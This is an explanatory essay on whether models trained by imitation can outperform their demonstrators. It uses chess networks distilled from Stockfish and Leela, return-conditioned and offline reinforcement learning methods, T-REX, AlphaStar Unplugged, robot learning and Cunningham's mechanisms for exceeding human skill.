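Here $s$ is the position, $a$ is the move, and $z$ is the winning chance each range represents. The program never examines the opponent's replies.

The players only determined which positions the network saw. If a player gave away a queen, the network learned that the move was terrible and how good the other available moves were. ChessBench avoids a weakness of expert records, which contain few examples of bad moves and their consequences, because it includes an evaluation of every possible blunder in every position.

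ChessBench also doesn't record which moves were popular among players, the information that imitators of human play, such as Maia, learn from. Taking the popularity of positions into account hurt performance in a smaller experiment. When the researchers showed a network each position as often as it had occurred in the original games, instead of equally often, the share of chess puzzles it could solve fell from 83.3% to 49.9%, probably because it saw less variety.

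Memorization can't explain the network's strength. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in a set of 10,000 puzzles also appear in the training data, yet the largest network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct.

### Why a rating of 2895 doesn't put the pupil above its teacher

Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength in three ways. They ran a tournament between programs, with 400 games for each pair. They entered programs on Lichess, where most of the opponents were other bots. They also had the largest network play 174 games on Lichess only against people.

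| Player | Tournament | Lichess, mostly bots | Lichess, people only | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-million-parameter network | 2025 | 2054 | not tested | 88.9% |
| 136-million-parameter network | 2259 | 2156 | not tested | 94.5% |
| 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | 2299 | 2895 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 2713 | not tested | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 2940 | not tested | 100% |

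The network's rating of 2895 is higher than its teacher's 2713, but the two ratings come from games against different sets of opponents. Against bots, the network's rating is 2299, compared with 1755 for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model. In the tournament, the network is rated 412 points below its teacher. By the Elo formula, it would score about 9 points in 100 games against the teacher.

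The network was rated 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player with the higher one would be expected to score 97% against a player with the lower one. The teacher's rating would presumably also be higher against people than against bots, but Ruoss and colleagues did not test this.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" offers three possible reasons for the difference between the network's ratings against people and against bots. First, people tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on and give the network more time to make a mistake. Second, few people on Lichess play bots regularly, so the ratings of people and bots may no longer be comparable. Third, the network occasionally makes a tactical mistake, and bots may exploit these mistakes more reliably than people do.

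Strong players who reviewed the network's games found some support for the third reason. They described an aggressive style, with frequent sacrifices that pose difficult problems even when they are not objectively correct. This works well against people, but when the network lost to a bot, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn move.

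The first reason is a flaw in the training data, which gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it took 3 moves or 15. In an overwhelmingly won position, the network therefore rates many moves equally and can switch between plans without finishing the game. To prevent this on Lichess, the program checks whether the network gives each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning. If Stockfish confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest.

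The program on Lichess therefore used some search. Stockfish took over only when the game was almost won, so it can't explain how the network reached those positions. It may still have turned some draws into wins, and Ruoss and colleagues don't report how much it added to the rating.

The network also plays worse in positions unlike those it trained on. The smallest version was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 against bots in Fischer random (freestyle) chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

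Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points in the tournament, while then doubling the size added only 40. If every further doubling also added 40 points, the network would have to be about a thousand times larger to match its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a larger network would close the gap or whether a better design is necessary.

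### Learning values or copying moves

The most useful experiment for understanding imitation compares three networks that learned different things from Stockfish. One learned the value of each move, as described above. Another learned the value of each position, and chose the move leading to the worst position for the opponent. The third learned to predict only the move that Stockfish ranked best, which is behavioural cloning with an engine instead of a person as the demonstrator.

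All three networks had 9 million parameters. Each network was trained on data from the same million games in the first comparison, and on the same number of examples, 40 million, in the second. The ratings below give each network's lead over the one that copied moves.

| What the network learned | Puzzles solved | Chose Stockfish's best move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
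|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns of results, which are from training on the same games, learning the value of each move was well ahead. But a million games supplied 1.6 billion move values and only about 55 million positions or best moves. With equal numbers of examples, learning move values was no better than learning position values. About half of the 492-point lead therefore came from having more data.

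About half of the lead remained, with networks that learned values still about 250 Elo points stronger than the one that copied moves, enough for an expected score of 81% against it. The copied moves also took the most computation to produce, because Stockfish had to evaluate every legal move in a position to find the best one.

This is probably because a best move on its own contains less information. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%. A network that copies moves learns only that the first is correct. If it gives the first move a probability of 90%, its training loss is 0.105 whether it puts the other 10% on the second move, which is nearly as good, or on the third, which probably loses. A network that learns values is penalized much more for overrating the third move than for confusing the first two.

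The results fit this explanation. When both were trained on the same games, the network that copied moves chose Stockfish's best move almost as often as the network that learned position values (56.7% versus 58.5% of the time). But it was 257 Elo points weaker, so its mistakes were probably more serious.

Ruoss and colleagues suspect that copying would work almost as well as learning values if the network were trained on the engine's ratings of all the moves instead of only its first choice. They did not test this, but networks trained on self-play games provide some evidence, because those networks learn what share of a search went to each move.

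Records of human play contain even less information, since a recorded move may not be good. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes one of the largest recent attempts to learn from such records. Its network has 210 million parameters and learned from about a billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800. Those games contain 71 billion moves, more than four times the number of evaluations in ChessBench.

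The network was rated 1837 in games against a weakened Stockfish. Another version, trained further on games by players rated at least 2200, was rated 1890. These ratings are on Stockfish's own scale, so they can't be compared directly with Lichess ratings. Badanin describes the model as far weaker than the strongest networks that play without search, including DeepMind's, and says strength was not the goal.

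### Networks that learned from their own searches

Self-play programs such as AlphaGo Zero also rely on distillation, but their teacher is their own search. In effect, the network learns to predict the search's result without running it.

These networks can play without search in two ways. The program can play the move the network gives the highest probability, which requires running the network only once. Or it can use the network to evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best result, which looks one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues tested both methods with two self-play systems: AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

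| System | Most probable move | Best evaluation | With 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 478 points to AlphaZero's stronger method and 440 to Leela's. DeepMind's network was 412 points below the Stockfish it learned from. These three systems have different designs and training data, but all fell short of a modest search by a similar amount. The gap varies with how long the search lasts and how good the network is. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, reports a rating of 1,658 without search for a much smaller network, with 6.3 million parameters. Its rating rises to 2,456 with 100 search steps and 3,251 with 100,000.

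Leela's team responded to DeepMind's paper within weeks by testing its own networks on difficult puzzles. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports that the team's newest networks were significantly better than DeepMind's largest. One of them, playing its most probable move, was more accurate than DeepMind's network was after evaluating every legal move. The team took DeepMind's figures from a chart, but Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind also found that Leela's networks were stronger than theirs without search.

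Full games later gave the same result. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained the network CF-240M on 500 million stored games that an older Leela had played against itself. Monroe and colleagues trained Leela-CF, which has an improved design, on similar stored games. Both teams set the rating of DeepMind's largest network at 2299 and rated their own networks relative to it.

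| Network | Method | Rating | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's largest | Best evaluation | 2299 | 427 |
| CF-240M (2024) | Most probable move | 2347 | 12.8 |
| CF-240M (2024) | Best evaluation | 2385 | 256 |
| Leela-CF (2026) | Most probable move | 2374 | 7.6 |
| Leela-CF (2026) | Best evaluation | 2466 | 152 |

With a lead of 167 points, Leela-CF would score about 72% against DeepMind's network while doing about a third of the computation. Much of the improvement seems to come from better design. Older Leela networks combined information from neighboring squares one step at a time, and Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that they were poor at connecting pieces on distant squares. The newer networks can relate any two squares directly.

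The table also supports the suggestion that copying works better when a network is trained on more than the teacher's first choice. CF-240M and Leela-CF both learned how much of a search went to each move. CF-240M was only 38 points weaker when it played the most probable move than when it used the other method, and Leela-CF was 92 points weaker. The gap was about 250 points for DeepMind's network that copied single moves. The comparison is loose because the same internal calculations support both methods in the Leela networks. The gap was also larger in AlphaZero and the older Leela network, at 215 and 126 points.

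*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that BT4, another Leela network, played five games without search against a player rated above 2100 and won them all. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because someone with an 80% chance of winning each game would win five in a row about a third of the time.

Other recent projects have connected chess networks to language models. Badanin's survey includes Queen, which has a reported rating of 2697 and can explain its moves. It also includes ChessLFM, a small language model trained on Stockfish's output that reaches about 2000 with a shallow search. These ratings may not be comparable with one another or with those above. Badanin writes that engines that search are still far stronger than any model that doesn't.

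In some positions, however, a network's immediate evaluation is more accurate than an engine's after a very long search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break. Their network, CF-240M, gave the only drawing move a probability of 93% and rated a draw by far the most likely result. Stockfish still rated its own side the equivalent of seven pawns ahead after examining 11 billion positions. But Stockfish was not the network's teacher. The researchers also chose this example to show their network's strengths, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

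### Has any pupil beaten its teacher?

DeepMind's network took an average of 57 milliseconds per move, much less than its teacher, Stockfish, which took about 1.5 seconds because it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. Dividing the time equally was inefficient, since Stockfish spent as much of it on absurd moves as on good ones. When Stockfish could divide the same 1.5 seconds freely, its rating was 224 points higher.

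Ruoss and colleagues don't report a match at equal time, in which Stockfish would have 57 milliseconds to use freely, but Braun's results allow a rough guess at how it would do. They imply that an older Stockfish gained 130 to 140 rating points each time the number of positions it could examine doubled, from 50,000 to 100,000 and then to 200,000. Reducing Stockfish's time from 1.5 seconds to 57 milliseconds would mean halving it nearly five times. If each halving lowered Stockfish's rating by 130 points, the rating would fall from 2935 to about 2320, almost the same as the network's 2299.

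This estimate could easily be wrong by a few hundred points, because it combines different versions of Stockfish and different rating scales. The network also ran on a chip designed for neural networks and would be much slower on an ordinary computer. Ruoss and colleagues expect that their models would do poorly in computer chess tournaments that limit computation. The network might match Stockfish on suitable hardware, but nobody has shown that it can beat Stockfish.

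In their impact statement, Ruoss and colleagues write that their method needs a strong teacher, which they call an oracle, and is "unlikely to significantly outperform" it. They argue that such training therefore has little potential to produce unexpected new abilities.

A model can in principle outperform a teacher whose errors are inconsistent, as models of clinical psychologists did. Stockfish's quick evaluations also contain some noise. For example, the engine reused results from earlier moves when evaluating later ones in the same position, so its evaluations of the first few moves were less accurate.

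But the network's own errors appear to matter much more than Stockfish's. In a test with the small network, the researchers gave Stockfish up to ten times as long to evaluate each move. The network's puzzle accuracy was 84.0% with the usual 50 milliseconds, 85.4% with 100, 84.3% with 200 and 83.3% with 500. With 1,000 puzzles, differences this small could be due to chance. If Stockfish's mistakes had been holding the network back, more time per move should have helped. The researchers tried only longer times. A more revealing test would give Stockfish much less time, such as one millisecond per move, to see whether a large network could then surpass it.

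Leela's developers report that some networks trained on recorded games became stronger than the networks that generated those games. Haque (2021) explains that the project trained some networks through self-play and others only on the records of those self-play games. The second group was stronger, so the team used those networks in tournaments. Monroe and colleagues likewise say that Leela-CF surpassed the model that generated its training data.

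In these cases, though, the player being imitated was a network combined with search. Leela-CF learned from games in which the older network examined about 600 positions before each move. Beating that network without search is much easier than beating the player that produced the games. Leela-CF also has nearly twice as many parameters (191 million compared with about 100 million), so the comparison doesn't show that it would win with equal computation.

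Self-play programs can improve beyond their teachers because each new network also searches, starting from better guesses, and its games provide better training targets for the next network. DeepMind's network learned from a fixed set of evaluations, so it did not go through this cycle.

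## How much more can be learned when the record shows who won?

Stockfish could evaluate every legal move in ChessBench, but most records of human decisions come without such an evaluator. They show what people did and, usually, how it turned out, which is still more than Maia or ChessFormer used. The result of one game is weak evidence about any single move in it, but results over many games can show that a popular move tends to lose, which is the kind of shared error that lowering the temperature cannot remove.

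The simplest way to use results is to discard the losing games. A more ambitious way is to estimate how good each recorded move was and build a new strategy from the best ones.

### Copying only the winners

Suppose a training program drops the games that a player lost and clones the rest. A move's share of the winners' choices is its original share multiplied by how often it led to a win, rescaled so that the shares add up to one:

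$$P(a\mid\text{win})=\frac{P(a)\,P(\text{win}\mid a)}{P(\text{win})}$$

Training only on the winners' moves corrects a shared error only if the error lowers the chance of winning enough to outweigh how common it is. In the earlier trap example, 55% of players fall into the trap, 30% find the right move and 15% make other mistakes. If players win 60% of games after the right move and 20% after any other, the right move makes up 56% of the winners' choices and the trap 34%. An imitator trained on those choices and run at a temperature near zero plays the right move every time. But if players who fall into the trap win 40% of their games and the other win rates stay the same, the trap makes up 51% of the winners' choices, and the imitator falls into it every time.

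Most single moves have a small effect on who wins. If one move wins 52% of games and its alternative wins 50%, keeping only the winners' moves raises the ratio of the better move to the other by just 4%. This filter also keeps the winners' mistakes.

Filtering can work very well where success depends on one or two crucial steps. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tested it in a small grid world with three rooms. The first contains a key, the second is empty, and the third has a door that gives a reward only if the player picked up the key. The record consisted of 10,000 attempts by a player who moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. A clone of all the attempts succeeded 1.6% of the time, while a clone of only the successful ones succeeded 95.1% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, of which only about 31 would have been successful, the filtered clone still reached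 69.9%. Although the player moved at random, its steps in the successful attempts must have led to the key, and the clone learned this pattern.

The main drawback of filtering is lost data. Chen and colleagues also cloned recordings of a program learning to play Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, a clone of the whole Breakout record scored 139, but a clone of the best tenth scored only 29. In Pong, the score fell from 85 to 2.5. These records were small, at 500,000 steps per game. But filtering helped with an even smaller record, of no more than about 400,000 steps, from a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. Keeping only the best tenth raised the clone's score from 28 to 71, where 100 is an expert program's level. Chen and colleagues point out that the only way to find the best fraction to keep is to test the resulting clones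 in new trials.

### Asking the model for a win

A designer can label every game with its result and train one model on all of them, instead of discarding the losing games. When the model plays, the program gives it the label for a win, and the model predicts what an eventual winner would do.

Decision Transformer is the best-known version of this idea. Its input is a sequence that repeats three items for every step: the total reward still to come, the situation and the action. For step $t$ of a game that ends at step $T$, the reward still to come is

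$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$. During training, the program knows this figure because the game is already over. During play, the user chooses a target, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the model earns it. Everything else is ordinary prediction of the next action.

The method keeps the information in the losing games, which helps when data are scarce. Decision Transformer scored 268 in Breakout, although results varied widely across its three training runs. Over nine sets of recordings from simulated robots, it averaged 75, compared with 46 for plain cloning. In the key-and-door world, it did about as well as the filtered clone.

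A model of this kind learns what players did when they got a certain result, so a request for a result that nobody achieved is outside its training data. Chen and colleagues found that in one Atari game, Seaquest, a target above the best recorded score could still improve play, but the model still scored only 2.5 there on a scale where a professional scores 100.

Ratings can also serve as labels. The 2014 Go network that took a player's rank as an input gained only about 135 Elo points when it imitated 9-dan instead of 1-dan players. A rank label specifies which players to imitate, but it doesn't give a network the ability to play as well as they do.

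In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen found that a text model trained only to predict the next character of Lichess games could work out the players' skill without a label. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal numbers whether the players were strong or weak. The model evidently estimates their strength because this helps it predict their moves. Karvonen then averaged the internal numbers over games by strong players and subtracted the average for weak players. Adding this difference to the model's internal numbers during play pushed it toward the moves it associated with stronger players.

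The effect depended on how the game began. From the normal starting position, the adjustment raised the model's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish only from about 70% to 72%. When each game began with 20 random moves, the win rate rose from about 17% to 43%. This is probably because random moves look like the play of very weak players, and the model continued in that style until the adjustment corrected its estimate of the players' skill. The adjustment recovered skill that the model already had. Since the training games included strong players, the experiment doesn't show a model becoming better than the players it learned from.

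### When success was luck

Suppose a game has two options. The safe option always earns 5 points. The gamble earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 1. Every recorded player who earned 10 points had gambled, so a model asked for 10 points will gamble every time and average 1 point, when the safe option would have earned it 5. More data or a lower temperature won't help, because all the recorded 10-point games show the same choice.

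Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this flaw affects every method that conditions on the result of a single game. One of their examples has three actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. One always earns 1 point. Another earns 1 point half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. Among the recorded players who earned exactly 1 point, a third had taken this gamble. A model that copies them in the same proportions therefore averages

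$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)=-0.17$$

In this case a low temperature would solve the problem, because most of the players who earned 1 point had played safe.

The distortion is milder when the only results are win and loss. Keeping only the winners' play then always raises the share of the better option relative to the worse one, but the worse option can remain more common if enough players chose it. If 80% of players gamble and win 40% of the time, while 20% play solidly and win 60% of the time, 73% of the winners are gamblers.

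Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve the result it is asked for only if that result carries no information about chance events. The dice always fell well for the lucky gamblers, so a model that learns only from their games learns to play as if the dice were loaded. The remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded games into groups so that knowing a game's group does not help predict how chance events turned out. It then labels each game with the average result of its group. In the two-option game, all the gamblers would fall into one group, labeled 1, and all the cautious players into another, labeled 5.

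ESPER was tested on a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the player wins by building a tile worth 128. Decision Transformer won 57% of the time and ESPER won 81%. Decision Transformer did no better with the full record of 5 million steps than with 5% of it.

In chess, the opponent's reply is a chance event to the player choosing a move, even though the game has no dice. A third test used Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes neglected the rightmost column. Part of the record came from a player who always dropped pieces in that column, which works only when the opponent neglects it. ESPER averaged 0.99, where 1 means winning every game. Decision Transformer scored clearly lower, though the paper gives its score as 0.8 in a table and no more than 0.2 in the text. However, ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how the game responds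 to actions, and its results can vary from one training run to the next.

### Inferring the goal from ranked attempts

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert solves a task from learning why the expert acts that way. If a program can infer what the players were trying to achieve, it can pursue the same goal more effectively than they did. Inferring the goal is called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method looks for a goal that makes the players appear nearly optimal, so it tends to treat their mistakes as intentional.

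Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoid this by asking which attempts were better than others. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to give each situation a number of points, so that better attempts collect more points in total. If two attempts $i$ and $j$ have predicted totals $\hat J_i$ and $\hat J_j$, the network's probability that $j$ is the better one is

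$$\frac{e^{\hat J_j}}{e^{\hat J_i}+e^{\hat J_j}}$$

A lead of 2 points gives a probability of 88%. The curve relating leads to probabilities has the same shape as in the Elo formula. Training adjusts the points until the probabilities fit the ranking. A second program then learns to collect as many points as possible.

In tests on eight Atari games, T-REX received 12 recordings for each game. They showed a program at different stages of learning and were ranked from worst to best, with the score hidden.

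| Game | Best recorded score | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. It also beat the best of a set of novice human players in three of five games. The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. When paid volunteers compared the recordings, they agreed with the true scores in only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

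However, to reach these scores, the second program played each game for another 50 million frames, and only its goal came from the record. This makes T-REX closer to self-play than to imitation, except that its program collects inferred points and has no access to the real score. This extra play would be impossible in a field without a simulator.

The inferred goal can also be wrong. In Hero, pursuing it led to a score of zero. In Pong, the network learned to give more points to long games without a clear winner. The huge score in Q*bert came from luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the recordings. The network's points matched the true score poorly in that game, so the success seems to have been partly accidental.

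A related method, D-REX, does without the ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone the demonstrator and let the clone play with more and more random moves mixed in. They assume that more randomness means worse play, which gives them a ranked set of attempts for T-REX to learn from. They also prove a condition under which the result is certain to beat the demonstrator:

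$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal D)>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible play. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new policy's behavior is from optimal, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the inferred points for any situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and errors of up to 0.01 per situation, the last term is 2 points. The method can tolerate more error when the demonstrator is weaker. ChessFormer also gained most from the weakest players, though for a different reason.

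*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that adding randomness may not make play steadily worse in complex tasks, although D-REX assumes it does. It also criticizes both methods for fixing the inferred goal before the new trials begin, because that goal may be misleading in situations that no demonstrator reached.

### Joining the good parts of different games

Offline reinforcement learning tries to find the policy that gets the best results, using only a fixed record. Its advantage over copying winners is clearest when good decisions are spread across different games. Suppose Dana and Eli each play a two-stage game in which the higher total score wins, and both reach the same position after the first stage.

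| | Opening | Finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | good, 4 points | bad, 0 points | 4 |
| Eli | bad, 1 point | good, 5 points | 6 |
| Best combination | good, 4 points | good, 5 points | 9 |

A program that copies only winning games copies Eli's play, including the bad opening, and scores 6. A model asked for 6 points, the highest total on record, does the same. If asked for 9, it has no example to follow, because the record connects the good opening with a total of 4. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes this difficulty in joining parts of different records as the central limitation of Decision Transformer.

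A value-based learner works backward from the end. At the crossroads, Eli's finish is worth 5 and Dana's 0, so the crossroads is worth 5 to anyone who continues correctly. The good opening is therefore worth 4 + 5 = 9 and the bad one 1 + 5 = 6. The learner plays Dana's opening and Eli's finish, a game that neither of them played. In general, it looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

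where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ is the situation that follows. If chance affects what follows, the learner averages over the possibilities. This protects it from the luck problem, because the failed gambles count as well as the successful ones.

This works only if the two halves meet at the same point. Dana and Eli reached the same crossroads, but two chess games rarely share a middle-game position, so the learner depends, as it does with voting, on a network that recognizes when different positions are similar.

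Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, is a widely used method of this kind. On the small Atari records described above, it scored 104 in Q*bert, about as much as a professional gamer, compared with 17 for plain cloning and 15 for Decision Transformer. In Breakout it scored 211, compared with 139 for cloning.

CQL does much worse when rewards arrive late. On one set of Hopper recordings, it scored 111 with rewards recorded at every step. When Chen and colleagues moved the whole reward to the final step, CQL's score fell to 9, while Decision Transformer's hardly changed, from 107.6 to 107.3. In the key-and-door world, CQL succeeded only 13% of the time. The equation passes value back one step at a time, so a reward at the end of a long game passes through many estimates, each with its own error. This is a serious weakness for learning from chess games, where the only reward is the result.

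### Moves that nobody tried

Two games could have identical rules except that a certain sacrifice wins in one and loses in the other. If no recorded player made the sacrifice, the records of the two games could be the same. A learner that has only the record can't tell which game it is in, whatever method it uses.

A network can still guess the value of a move that nobody played in a given position. If it has seen thousands of knight forks, it may recognize a new one, and its guess may well be right. But the record can't confirm the guess, and value-based learners are especially prone to acting on overestimates because they choose the move with the highest estimated value. Suppose 25 untried moves each give a 50% chance of winning, and the network's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The highest estimate will be around 70% on average. The learner will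 choose that move and will also overrate every earlier move that leads to the position. In self-play, the program would try the move, lose some games and lower its estimate, but it can't do this with a fixed record.

For this reason, offline methods are deliberately pessimistic. CQL lowers its value estimates for actions the record doesn't support, and other methods penalize a policy for departing from what the demonstrators did. Paster and colleagues describe both as ways to keep the learned policy within the range of the recorded data. The program can then combine recorded decisions in new ways, but it will seldom choose a move that would have surprised all the demonstrators.

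### A large test on human games

Most of these experiments used recordings of programs in simple environments. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), by Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues at DeepMind, applied offline reinforcement learning to a much larger record of human play. The data came from about 1.4 million StarCraft II games between players rated above 3,500, the same minimum as for AlphaStar Supervised. The agents could not play any games during training, and the reward depended only on whether the recorded player had won.

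The most successful agents first learned to predict what the players would do and how often players in each situation went on to win. They then used the win predictions to favor actions that led to better situations. Because the win predictions come directly from final results, this method avoids passing value back through a long chain of estimates. It can still combine parts of different games. In Dana and Eli's game, players earned an average of 2.5 points from the crossroads onward, so the good opening appears to be worth 6.5 and the bad one 3.5. Both figures are too low, but they put the openings in the right order.

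The best agent won 90% of its games against AlphaStar Supervised, a lead of about 380 Elo points. AlphaStar Supervised had already benefited from filtering, since the last stage of its training used only games won by top players. This is strong evidence that a large human record contains much more skill than the earlier agent had learned from it. However, the agents also had different network designs, so the use of results may not explain the whole lead. The score against another program also doesn't show how the agent would rank among the people it learned from.

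### Robots that outperform their operators

People usually teach robots by operating them remotely, and the controls can make a skilled person clumsy. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations with a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. A model trained to imitate these demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object. Their method took 12 seconds, which they describe as ten times faster, although it is closer to eight.

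The program learns from the demonstrations only how close each situation is to the finished task. It then earns a reward for getting closer, whether or not it moves as the demonstrator did. When it passes through unfamiliar situations between two familiar ones, it estimates their closeness to the finished task by interpolation, so it isn't penalized for taking a shortcut. In a simulated maze where the demonstrators could accelerate only gently, the program reached the goal every time, using only actions outside the demonstrators' range. Plain cloning reached the goal 12% of the time.

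Li and colleagues gave the robot no hand-written reward, but they did train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator before moving it to the real arm. As with T-REX, the goal came from the record, and the robot learned how to reach it through new trials. The method also needs a task with a clear end point, so that progress toward it can be defined.

*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) studied tasks that operators can hardly perform, such as carrying a plate of loose tomatoes with two robot arms. An AI coding agent wrote guardrails, which are software that adjusts the operator's commands to prevent typical failures such as tilting the plate. It revised them after watching recordings of further attempts. The researchers trained a policy on the operators' attempts made with guardrails and kept guardrails in place when the policy ran.

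| Task | Operator alone | Operator with guardrails | Learned policy with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying tomatoes | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| Standing a marker upright | 10% | 90% | 60% |
| Pouring wine | 0% | 90% | 60% |

The policy did far better than an unaided person but never better than its demonstrators, who were people with guardrails. Without the guardrails, its success rates fell to 0%, 40% and 40%. The robot did not practice by itself and received no reward, but people carried out new attempts for the program to learn from, each labeled as a success or failure.

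Song and colleagues also compared a policy trained on all the attempts with one trained only on the successful ones. With guardrails in place, training on the failures as well raised the success rate from 60% to 70% with the tomatoes, from 50% to 60% with the marker and from 40% to 60% with the wine. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the differences could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the Atari results, where discarding the worse attempts left too little to learn from. Failed attempts can be useful because they can contain many good actions before the one that caused the failure.

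## Can a model combine what different demonstrators know?

Joining Dana's opening to Eli's finish was possible only because the record showed how many points each stage earned. Most writing has no score. But its authors know different things, and a model trained on all their work might give a lawyer's answer to a legal question and a doctor's answer to a medical one. It might also combine their knowledge to answer a question that neither the lawyer nor the doctor could alone.

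### Five ways to outperform people by imitating them

Cunningham describes five mechanisms: noise, specialization, interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge. Cancelling noise, the usual explanation for ChessFormer, can meet his weak, medium and strong standards.

Specialization helps because people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the usual answer to a question will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. It can therefore meet the strong standard, which is to beat every individual over a wide range of subjects. The super-strong standard compares the model with the best person for each question, and even perfect selection would only match that person. The model also follows whoever writes most on a subject, even when they are wrong. Cunningham notes that when a user asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos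 in 2023, it listed them, much as an astrologer would.

Interpolation means combining what several people know to answer a question none of them can. In a version of Cunningham's formal example with invented numbers, a field yields 8 tonnes with three treatments. One farmer has left out the second treatment and harvested 4 tonnes, and another has left out the third and harvested 6. Neither knows the yield when both are left out. A model that learns from both farmers can work out that the omissions reduced the yield by 4 and 2 tonnes, and predict a yield of 2 tonnes. This is correct only if the two losses add together, as Cunningham's model assumes. His closest real case is GPT-3, which handled Catalan fairly well although only 0.02% of its training text was in that language. It could presumably answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could, but he gives no example.

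A learner's priors are the assumptions it starts with, such as whether it expects a smooth curve or a repeating cycle. Cunningham imagines a language model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle nobody has noticed. If a user asks whether there is a cycle, the model predicts an astronomer's answer, which is no. If the user types "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model might complete the sentence with a position that fits the cycle. Its knowledge of the cycle would appear only with the right kind of prompt.

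Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use in their judgments but can't put into words. For example, many people can recognize a good summary without being able to write one. Cunningham cites a model that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. However, training on ratings goes beyond imitating writers. Cunningham also points out that the people who wrote the competing summaries had no clear incentive to satisfy the raters' criteria.

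According to Cunningham, only interpolation, priors and tacit knowledge can meet the super-strong standard. This is slightly too strict, because averaging can also meet it when opposite errors cancel exactly, though in a large crowd somebody will usually be closer to the truth than the average. He admits he has no clear example of a language model beating people through interpolation or better priors.

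### When people write about what they know

Specialization is easier to test. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Natalie Abreu, Edwin Zhang and two colleagues call it skill selection, in which the model answers each question as the demonstrators who know the subject would.

Zhang's earlier proof that sampling can't beat the best demonstrator assumed that every demonstrator was equally likely to have supplied any given answer. Skill selection drops this assumption. If $g(i\mid x)$ is the probability that the recorded answer to question $x$ came from demonstrator $i$, the imitator learns a weighted average:

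$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\sum_{i} g(i\mid x)\,f_i(y\mid x)$$

With two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, an imitator that samples from this average can outscore both only if

$$E\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x(f)$ is the average reward that a demonstrator's answers earn on question $x$. The first bracket is how much better $a$ is at the question, and the second is how much more often $a$ answers it. Their product is positive when the better person writes more.

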